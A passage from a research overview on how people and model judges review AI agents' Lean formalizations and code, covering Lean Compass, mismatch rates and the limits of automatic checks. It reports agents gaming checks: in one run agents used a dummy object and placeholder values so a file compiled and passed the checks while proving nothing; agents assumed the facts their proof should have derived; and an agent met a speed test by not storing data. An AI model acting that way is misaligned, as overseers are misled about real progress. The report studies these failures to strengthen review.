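In real projects, such errors are harder to see. Some come from Lean's rule that a function must return a value for every input. For example, Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, gives an infinite sum of real numbers the value 0 if it doesn't converge. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes agents formalizing an upper bound on a sum. Their first version was true even of sums that grow forever, because those sums were assigned the value 0. The agents had to add the condition that the sum converges, which a human reader would have taken for granted.

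Other statements lack a condition that the source contains. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, had agents formalize a logic textbook. One of the textbook's rules allows the conclusion that everything has a property if an arbitrary object y has it. The condition that ensures y is arbitrary comes at the end of a long definition, and the agents left it out. Without it, the rule permits invalid inferences, such as concluding that all numbers are even because one number is. Lean accepted the faulty rule because it is a well-formed definition, even though the logic it defines is unsound.

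*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a missing condition in a collection of results that OpenAI published with Lean formalizations. One manuscript requires a shape to be two-dimensional, but the Lean version doesn't. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the difference, but a reader who relied only on the kernel's check would not know about it.

*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such mismatches occur. Its agents formalized 20 research papers on mathematical optimization, and all 20 projects compiled with no missing proofs. Four experts then compared the 494 definitions, theorems and other items with the papers, with two experts reading each paper. They found 21 mismatches (4.3%), spread over seven papers. One paper had 6 among its 24 items, so someone who relies on a single paper cannot assume the average rate applies to it.

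Some mismatches can arise while agents are trying to finish a proof. After repeated failures, the system let them add assumptions they thought the statement was missing. In one case, they assumed the key facts that the proof should have derived. A person who approved the statement before the proof began would need to read it again afterwards.

### How Lean Compass selects what to read

A statement can look right while one of the definitions behind it is wrong. Guu imagines a library in which "IsPrime" means a prime number greater than 3. Someone could then use the library to prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumes that "IsPrime" covers every prime would believe this of all primes, although it is false for 2 and 3.

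The reader therefore has to look up the definitions and the definitions they rely on. Lean Compass, part of Yanahama and Sannai's Lean Atlas, automatically lists the ones that matter.

1. It builds a graph of the theorems and definitions in the project, with a link from each item to every other item it mentions. It leaves out Lean's standard library and Mathlib.

2. It labels each link by where the mention occurs. In Lean, every item has a type and a value. A theorem's type is its statement and its value is its proof. A definition's type describes the kind of object it defines, such as a function from customers to amounts of money, and its value is the actual formula.

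3. It removes the links that occur only in a theorem's proof. It keeps links from statements, and all links from definitions, including those in their formulas.

4. Starting from the theorem that the reader cares about, it follows the remaining links until it finds nothing new. It then adds any axioms, meaning statements that the project assumes without proof.

The items it has reached, including the theorem itself, are the ones to read.

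Suppose the billing firm had an agent prove in Lean that an upgrade halfway through the month never costs more than half the new monthly price. The theorem's statement mentions the upgrade charge, which is calculated by subtracting a credit for the unused days. The proof also uses a small result that the credit is never negative. Compass would drop this result and list the theorem, the charge and the credit. If the credit formula contained the discount error, the theorem would still be true. The mistake would be in one of the three listed items, but the reviewer would still have to recognize it.

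Yanahama and Sannai give a larger example from a project on Brownian motion, a mathematical model of continuous random movement. The main theorem is that a process constructed in the project is a Brownian motion. The theorem and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, total 227 items. Compass removes the 213 (93.8%) that matter only to the proof, leaving 14.

A reader can ignore a proof's intermediate results because they can't change what the theorem's statement means. That meaning depends on the terms in the statement, their definitions, and whatever those definitions use, all of which Compass keeps. The intermediate results may be badly named or peculiar, but the kernel has checked that the proof establishes exactly this statement. If the 14 items are right, and the standard library and Mathlib are too, then the theorem means what the mathematician intended.

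The assumption about the libraries is reasonable, since so many people use them, but it can still mislead. For example, Mathlib gives a divergent sum the value 0 by convention. A reviewer who doesn't know this could read every item on the list and still misunderstand the theorem. Compass also offers no assurance about the items it drops, so anyone who wants to reuse one of the 213 in another project has to run Compass again with that item as the target.

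### How much is left to read

Yanahama and Sannai tried Compass on 38 theorems from six projects.

| Project | Average reduction | Items left per theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 99% | 1–2 |
| Carleson's theorem (convergence of Fourier series) | 96.2% | 5–105 |
| Brownian motion | 94.4% | 2–14 |
| PhysLib (theoretical physics) | 69.0% | 11–94 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (a community project, separate from Anthropic's) | 59.8% | 1–16 |
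| XMSS (digital signatures) | 27.3% | 8–22 |

Compass reduces the reading most when a long chain of theorems supports a statement in familiar terms. For six of the eight results in the prime number project, it left only the theorem itself to read, because everything else in the statement came from the trusted libraries. The signature project consists mostly of its own definitions, each of which can affect what its theorems mean, so Compass could remove much less.

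The percentages are a poor guide to how much a person must still read. Compass removed 88.1% of the items behind one of the Carleson theorems but still left 105, whereas no theorem in the signature project left more than 22. Yanahama and Sannai counted items but did not time anyone reading them. One item may be a single line and another a structure with a dozen conditions, so removing 94% of the items may not cut review time by 94%.

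A short statement can also require a lot of reading. Guu formalized a central result of the Moonshine Conjecture, which links number theory to the Monster, an enormous group of symmetries. The Lean theorem is three lines long, but to understand it, a reader must check how two libraries define "MonsterGroup", "jInvariant" and several other terms. Guu considers the libraries too large to inspect quickly.

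### How people and agents divide the work

Mathematicians seem to want to keep control of what agents prove. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 81.7% of students and researchers preferred full or partial human control over formalization. Two thirds wanted to direct the overall strategy and delegate the mechanical work.

Lea is a system that lets a mathematician step in while agents are working. In the one case its developers report, a mathematician used it to prove a formula that counts the ways of writing a number as a sum of positive whole numbers. The work took 38 sub-agent runs and 28 messages from the mathematician. Most messages confirmed a definition or an approach the agent had proposed, and the mathematician confirmed every new core definition before it was used.

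Only one sub-agent needed a substantive correction. It had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier result instead of the target. In the longest message of the project, the mathematician called the agent's proposed theorem "a valid statement, but not what we're after" and repeated the intended formula unchanged from an earlier message. The kernel could not have caught this mistake because the proof was valid.

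Patel and colleagues write that reviewing the agent's choices took little time because the mathematician knew the subject well, but they give no measurements and had no comparison with another system. The 28 messages show how one expert divided the work, and a less experienced user might have confirmed a bad definition.

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) contains 986,391 lines of Lean, mostly from formalizing papers on economics and computation. Human review concentrates on a compact file for each paper, which contains only the definitions and theorem statements. People compare this file with the paper, and a dashboard records which statements someone has checked. The project is for researchers who don't know Lean, but Garg acknowledges that checking the translation requires people who can read Lean.

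Garg's project also has a shared library that no person has validated. If a theorem in the compact file uses a definition from that library, the theorem's meaning depends on that definition, so by the reasoning behind Compass, the reviewer would have to read the definition too.

People have much more to do when a project must build its definitions from scratch. Feng and colleagues spent about six person-months on the logic textbook. They tracked more than 600 issues and directly rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, unstated assumptions and core theorems. When a proof failed because of the faulty rule about arbitrary objects, the agents couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the rule was wrong. In similar cases, the agents built workarounds on top of a false statement, and people had to undo everything that depended on it. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and newer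 models may need less correction.

In *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of Thurston's Geometrization Conjecture*, Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used one agent to write the proof and another to review it. But they state that the human authors "remain responsible" for the intended theorem statements and their interpretation.

### A run that passed every check and proved nothing

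Zhang and colleagues' LeanMarathon uses four kinds of agent to turn a research paper into Lean. Software merges a change only if it passes seven structural checks. The file must compile, and any gaps must be marked with placeholders. Every result needs a title, a statement and a proof in ordinary mathematical language beside the code. Its label must match the code in kind and name, and no two results may share a name. The written proof must cite the same results that the Lean proof uses. Every minor result must contribute to a later one, which helps catch agents that drift into irrelevant work.

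Under these checks, the system formalized all seven target theorems from two papers and proved 258 results in total. It failed to formalize OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The disproof relies on advanced number theory that Mathlib almost entirely lacks, and the checks did not allow the agents to assume the missing results. The agents instead used a dummy record in place of a number field, an object the proof needs, and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The file compiled and passed the checks but proved nothing about actual number fields.

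The run then stalled because later steps needed properties that the dummy didn't have. The agents kept returning to the same point and never proved the target. This is what one would expect from the argument behind Compass, since a fake object inside a proof can't produce a valid proof of a correctly stated theorem about points and distances. But the passing checks could still mislead someone who took them as a sign of progress, or who reused an intermediate result because its name sounded right.

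An earlier version of LeanMarathon shows why it helps to read statements before agents build on them. It worked on one of the two papers for about twelve days, filed 137 issues and proved none of the four target theorems. The repair agent had never seen the paper, so it invented mathematics that the paper doesn't contain. People stepped in twice and correctly diagnosed the problem, but by then it was too embedded to undo. Zhang and colleagues then gave the repair agent the paper and stopped other agents from giving up just because a proof was long. The new version finished in about three days with 16 issues. Both changes happened at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

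### When a review goes out of date

A reviewer's approval applies only to the version they read. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (Shum, 2026) applies this rule strictly in a project to formalize a probability textbook with 81 definitions and 127 theorems. An agent writes the Lean code, software checks that it compiles, and a separate review compares it with the textbook. If anyone changes the textbook passage, the Lean statement, a supporting result or a relevant part of the library, someone must repeat the review.

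The textbook can be wrong too. According to one theorem, a function that has a certain kind of integral on two neighboring intervals also has one on the combined interval, but the agent found a counterexample. The necessary condition appeared elsewhere in the book but not in the theorem. Shum refers suspected errors of this kind to the author, because changing the Lean statement to match the book would not help.

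Lea has a similar rule for papers that their authors are still writing. Only a person can mark a result as "audited", and the software removes the mark if the statement, the Lean code or any project file the code uses changes. In one example, an author claims that if d divides n, then d is at most n. Lea finds a counterexample, because every number divides zero. The author adds the condition that n is at least 1, and the new version needs a fresh audit. The definition of "divides" keeps its mark because nothing it depends on has changed. The mark doesn't guarantee careful reading, since an author can set it as casually as people approve commands.

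In larger projects, keeping reviews current may take more work than the first reading. To connect the two libraries behind the Moonshine result, Guu had to convert one of them to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib. After such a conversion, someone has to check that the definitions still mean the same thing, even if everything compiles. Staying on the old version avoids this work but misses later corrections. Guu uses the term "semantic debt" for what builds up when people reuse results whose meaning nobody has checked.

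Most users can't repeat these reviews themselves, so they have to trust the people who maintain the libraries. Guu expects these maintainers to become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. The Moonshine proof relies on a fixed copy of one library. Guu notes that even after the kernel accepts the proof, it is still unclear who will track changes to the original library or review the versions that later users rely on.

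## Whether human judgement of meaning can be removed

Lean Compass reduces what a person must read, but somebody still has to read it. A language model could read the remaining definitions too, and compare them with what the mathematician or the firm asked for. The main reason to doubt that this could ever replace human judgement is an argument about where specifications come from:

1. A check compares a result with a specification.
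2. The specification is somebody's attempt to state an intention, and the attempt can fail.
3. Checking the specification requires another statement of the intention to compare it with.
4. That statement can be wrong too, so it needs checking in turn.
5. The checking can therefore end only when somebody who holds the intention judges whether a statement or a result matches it.

The billing firm's tests omit discounts, so they don't express what the firm wants. A written pricing policy would expose the omission, but it may not cover customers whose discount runs out mid-month. Someone at the firm eventually has to decide what those customers should pay.

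### Testing the steps

Some checks seem to work without a specification, contrary to step 1. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) test Lean statements of formulas by calculating both sides at sample points, and also test whether a theorem's assumptions contradict each other. Both tests can be run without knowing what the formula's author wanted, because they rely on a general expectation that a theorem should be true and have some content. Nobody has to write that expectation down again for each theorem. If such expectations count as specifications, step 1 holds.

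These tests can show that a specification is wrong, but not what the correct one would be. One textbook statement bounds the difference between 1 and a sum calculated from a function f. Several model judges accepted a Lean translation of it, and the translation was faithful, but the numerical test found a function that violates the bound. Replacing the 1 with f(z)/f(0) makes the statement true. That may well be what the textbook's author meant, but only the author can confirm it.

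Step 2 matters more when an agent can work towards passing the check. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. When the agent could see Lean's error messages, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, but the number that two model judges also accepted as faithful rose only from 45 to 127. Translations that compiled but were not accepted as faithful increased from 9 to 76.

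Step 2 also has exceptions, because a specification can sometimes cover everything a person wants. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 256. A computer can check all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. The specification is complete if the client cares only about the output, but if the client also cares about speed or power use, someone has to decide that the specification should cover those too.

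For step 3, the other statement of the intention can be the person's original request. *Intent Formalization*, a 2026 paper, calls for software that turns such requests into checkable specifications, from single tests to full contracts for a piece of code. But the paper also describes the request as inherently incomplete, so comparing a specification with the request cannot recover what the person left out. Krentsel and colleagues treat every written statement of an intention as another part of the requirements, which may be incomplete like the rest. This is why the problem returns in step 4.

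Step 5 doesn't follow from the earlier steps. They show that written statements can't establish on their own that they match an intention, but not that a person has to judge every result. The firm could settle the discount rule once and let software apply it to a thousand upgrades. A model could also predict what the developer would decide, perhaps so well that asking her is rarely worth the time. The model might predict wrongly, but the developer might also misread the code.

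### Authority and accuracy

People often take the argument to support two claims. The first is that a person has authority over what was meant. If the firm's pricing manager decides that discounted customers get credit at the discounted rate, that is the rule, even if a model would choose a different one. The second is that a person is the most accurate detector of mismatches between the rule and the code. This doesn't follow from the first, since a proofreader is often better than the author at noticing that a sentence doesn't mean what the author intended.

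The five steps support the claim about authority, but they don't establish how accurate human judgement is. Experiments have to settle that, and people did poorly in some of the experiments described earlier. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, participants failed to fix 61% of the silent defects.

Zhang and colleagues compared an automatic rule with human reviewers. The rule accepts a translation if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. Three reviewers independently scored 59 translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. The rule's verdict matched the majority's on 54 of them (91.5%), and the majority judged only 2 of the 46 translations it accepted to be unfaithful. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases.

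Newer models then reviewed 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and people had already labelled. Claude Opus 5.5 examined each one with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its conclusions. Where two human reviewers agreed, the models matched them 84% to 91% of the time, and the third reviewer did so 77% to 84% of the time. The models also objected to four translations that most reviewers had approved, and Lean confirmed that two of these were wrong. One had dropped a condition without which the statement is false. However, the models missed 10 of the 57 translations that most reviewers considered unfaithful.

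Because the human majority was the standard, models could be shown to be better than people only where Lean settled the question. The reviewers, like the models, were reading statements from a textbook they had not written, so they had no special authority over what its author meant.

Models agree with people about software designs roughly as often as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two people judged whether designs met a list of criteria and agreed on 89.6% of 852 judgements. A single model judgement agreed with a human reviewer's 89.9% of the time on average. The models applied existing criteria, so they did not have to decide what counts as a good design.

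A model judge can also create work for people as agents improve. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but the later review found real errors in only 4. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the share of rejections that are real errors:

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Here e is the share of translations that are wrong, m is the judge's false-negative rate and f is its false-positive rate. Suppose both rates are 10%. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, 8% of the rejections are real errors, and a person who rules on them spends most of that time on false alarms.

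### The case for leaving meaning to models

A model can be useful without the authority to decide what a person meant. It can compare a specification with the person's words, ask about anything unclear, and predict the answers to questions not worth asking. If it does these things well enough, the person's own judgement of what they meant may become a formality.

Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, describe an agent for formalizing research-level mathematics unattended. They tested it on 771 theorems that have no public Lean version. For 700 of these, they had a machine-checked version in Mizar, another formal language. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each compared the agent's Lean theorem with the Mizar version. Separately, each model translated the Lean theorem back into English and compared the result with the English text the agent had started from. A Lean theorem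 passed only if all four verdicts were favorable. The other 71 had no Mizar version, so the models made only the English comparison.

Jana and colleagues used this judge to grade 3,084 attempts for each system they tested. With AIProver as a helper, Claude Code produced a file that compiled for every theorem and, according to the judge, a complete proof of the right theorem for 79.8%. Without AIProver, it produced a file that compiled for 92.2% and a complete proof of the right theorem for 41.9%. In the combined system, Claude Code also resolves ambiguities before the work starts, such as which type of number a theorem concerns. In Lea, a mathematician confirmed such choices.

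Mei and Douglas divide the work differently in their system, which formalizes formulas from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST. Each statement goes through a set of checks, and those that fail go into a document for human review, with the reason for the failure. Auditor agents then work through the document, following the guidelines for human reviewers. They fix simple discrepancies, such as a wrong convention, and the corrected statements go through the checks again. For harder cases, such as an assumption that the source never states, they write an analysis and leave the decision to an expert. When a correct statement fails because the source has a misprint, only an expert can approve it.

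Mei and Douglas write that the auditors greatly reduce the expert's work, but they did not measure how long the expert would have taken without the auditors. They report completing about 1,000 entries in two person-months. Proving seems to be faster than checking the statements, since 1,142 formulas across the library have complete proofs but only 641 have passed those checks.

The table shows how well the combined checks work compared with a single model judge, GPT-5.5, on three collections of statements with known labels. The combined checks use models to compare meanings, along with the numerical test and the test for empty statements.

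| Collection | Share of accepted statements that are wrong: GPT-5.5 | Combined checks | Share of correct statements flagged: GPT-5.5 | Combined checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Statements from Zhang and colleagues | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics) | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The combined checks let fewer errors through but raised many more false alarms, so the time auditors save depends on how many false alarms they can clear without the expert. The accepted-error rates would also differ in ordinary work, partly because the researchers planted errors in the first collection.

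### Errors that writer and judge share

Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. One formula in the Digital Library concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, listed by their distance from the origin. An agent's Lean version listed them by horizontal position instead. No such list exists, so the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other, and any conclusion would have followed from them. Every model judge that Mei and Douglas tried accepted the statement, and only their test for empty statements caught the error.

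AIProver's test has a similar weakness, because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the English versions of the 700 Mizar theorems and was also one of the two judges. If it got a Mizar definition wrong when writing the English, it might get it wrong again when judging. GPT-5.5, the other judge, could catch the error only if it didn't make the same one.

Jana and colleagues also used a smaller trained judge, FormalRx, to filter training data. Its verdict differed from that of an automatic test of logical equivalence on 4,033 of 16,570 translations that compiled. It rejected 1,395 statements that Lean could prove equivalent to the reference and accepted 2,638 that failed the test, though some of these may be equivalent even though the automatic proof search couldn't prove it. In a separate batch, it accepted 10 of 70 theorems whose conclusion was just "True".

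Models can share a bias towards strictness too. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), human annotators discussed three formulas they had initially disagreed on. They decided that two were faithful, rejecting a stricter reading that the model judges had also given. They never agreed on the third. More discussion of the wording might not have helped, but the person who wanted the formula could have told them what it was for.

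In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied how often reviewer agents notice software security flaws that tests miss. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, some with a single agent and others with several in different roles. The agents had to write a secure version of insecure code in 85 tasks and repair a vulnerability from a real project in the other 65. Of the 1,050 runs, 1,030 produced a valid trace.

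Bai and colleagues first checked that the code parsed and passed the available functional tests. They then applied a security scanner and a score for how easily an attacker could exploit the code. In 252 runs, the code passed the functional tests but raised a security concern. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures:

- In 82 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection.
- In 52, the agent introduced a new vulnerability.
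- In 36, the agent added a protection that was too weak.

One agent had to stop attackers from inserting their own commands into a program. It limited the input length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

Reviewer agents rarely flagged the confirmed problems. In one case, a planning agent's plan did not restrict which files a user could open, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer checked only that the feature worked. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of vulnerability, and these tasks accounted for 107 of the 170 failures.

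All seven frameworks were given the same tasks and prompts and used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. The repeated failures could have come from any of these. Bai and colleagues chose the later tasks partly to find more kinds of failure, so 170 out of 1,030 is not an estimate of how often agents fail. They also reviewed only the code that their security checks had flagged, so they may have missed other flaws.

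The study supports using different kinds of checks more than it supports human authority. Most tasks made clear that the code should be secure, and the scanner and the score had already pointed to the problems. Somebody would have had to explain what the code was for in only ten of the failures. Nine of these depended on conditions of use that the task did not specify, and in the other the purpose of the repair was unclear.

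### Intentions that form late and context nobody wrote down

People often discover what they want by seeing a result. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of someone who realizes only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund that refunds need human approval. A model could not have found that preference in earlier instructions, because the person had not formed it yet.

The model might still have predicted that the person would object. Krentsel and colleagues reply that a predictor can match every judgement a person has made so far and still be wrong about the next case. The same is true of a colleague who has known the person for years. Their argument shows that nobody can guarantee a prediction, but not that the predictions will be poor. The evidence so far is mixed. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging the user's consent.

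Some requirements go unwritten because they seem too obvious. Krentsel and colleagues had an agent try to speed up a program that stores data and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster by not storing the data. The test used predictable values, so the program could keep a single starting number and recreate each value when it was requested. The written requirements did not include storing users' data. An experienced engineer would probably have rejected this solution, and a good model reviewer might have too, without asking anyone.

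Other unwritten context is specific to an organization. For example, if a user deletes a file and the company later restores a backup, whether the file should come back depends on the company's obligations and promises to its customers. These differ between companies, so general knowledge of storage software isn't enough to decide.

Practitioners describe much the same problem. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at a software design conference in July 2026. The group broadly agreed that people should make the main design decisions, write the rules that agents follow and be accountable for the results. One reason was that a model lacks information about a team's skills or a company's strategy. A company can partly fix this by writing that information down. One participant described a document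 of binding rules that the agents read but only people may edit.

Accountability is a separate reason to keep a person involved, and it would hold even if models detected every error better than people do. One participant, speaking as a lawyer, said, "I need one human who is accountable and who I can punish." Other participants doubted that one person could answer for a very large system, and suggested that the AI's supplier might have to pay for damage instead.

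The participants also had no direct way to judge the quality of a harness and could look only at its output. Van Heesch and colleagues point out that good output may be due to an easy task or a capable model. Model judges, auditor agents and their guidelines are all parts of a harness, and a firm that relies on them has to check whether they apply its intentions correctly. If it can do that only by judging their results, it still needs people who know what the firm wants.

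The discussion involved a small group from one conference, and 12 of the 18 who filled in a questionnaire worked in academia. Most of those 18 rated their skill with AI tools as novice or intermediate. The group's views indicate what practitioners worry about, but a consensus among them does not show that agents cannot do the tasks the participants want to keep for themselves.

### Where human effort should go

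Krentsel and colleagues want people to resolve ambiguous requirements, decide which consequences are acceptable, judge how the software behaves in use, and approve how many users and how much data a change can affect. They do not call for people to review everything; agents would sort incidents, analyze logs and do preliminary reviews.

They propose two signals for when to ask a person. The first is that plausible readings of the requirements lead to different results. At the billing firm, software could find that a half-price customer's upgrade costs $15 under one reading and $22.50 under another. The pricing manager could settle that in a few seconds, whereas someone reviewing the finished code would have to think of discounts unprompted. The second is a case unlike any that people have already judged, such as a refund ten times larger than any earlier one. If nobody is available to answer,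 the agent should take only reversible actions.

Like Mitchell and colleagues, Krentsel and colleagues propose that people give their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. Krentsel and colleagues do not test whether their proposals save time or prevent errors, and the approach depends on the software finding the right cases.

Even if we knew exactly what people want, a change could pass its tests and still fail in use, because test conditions can differ from real ones. For example, a pricing manager can decide what discounted customers should pay, but can't tell from the code whether the payment system will time out on the last day of the month. To catch such problems, Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing changes gradually and watching what happens.

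### What would weaken the argument

The case for human reviewers would be much weaker if models predicted people's considered verdicts better than reviewers detect errors. The billing firm could test this with a few hundred changes, including some with silent defects and some whose purpose nobody had fully written down. Developers would review the changes as usual, and a model would use the same material to predict what each developer would decide with more time and information. Later, the developers would see what each change did to real invoices and give their considered verdicts.

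If the model's predictions matched these verdicts more often than the developers' first reviews did, the firm would make fewer mistakes by relying on the model for most changes. But the model could still be worse than the developers at catching the few most damaging errors.

Such a result would refute the claim that people are the best detectors of mismatches, but not the claim about authority, because the test itself uses the developers' considered verdicts as the standard of what is right. When the firm changed its pricing or a developer changed her mind, the firm would need new verdicts to check whether the model's predictions were still good. For stable work, a small sample each month might be enough.
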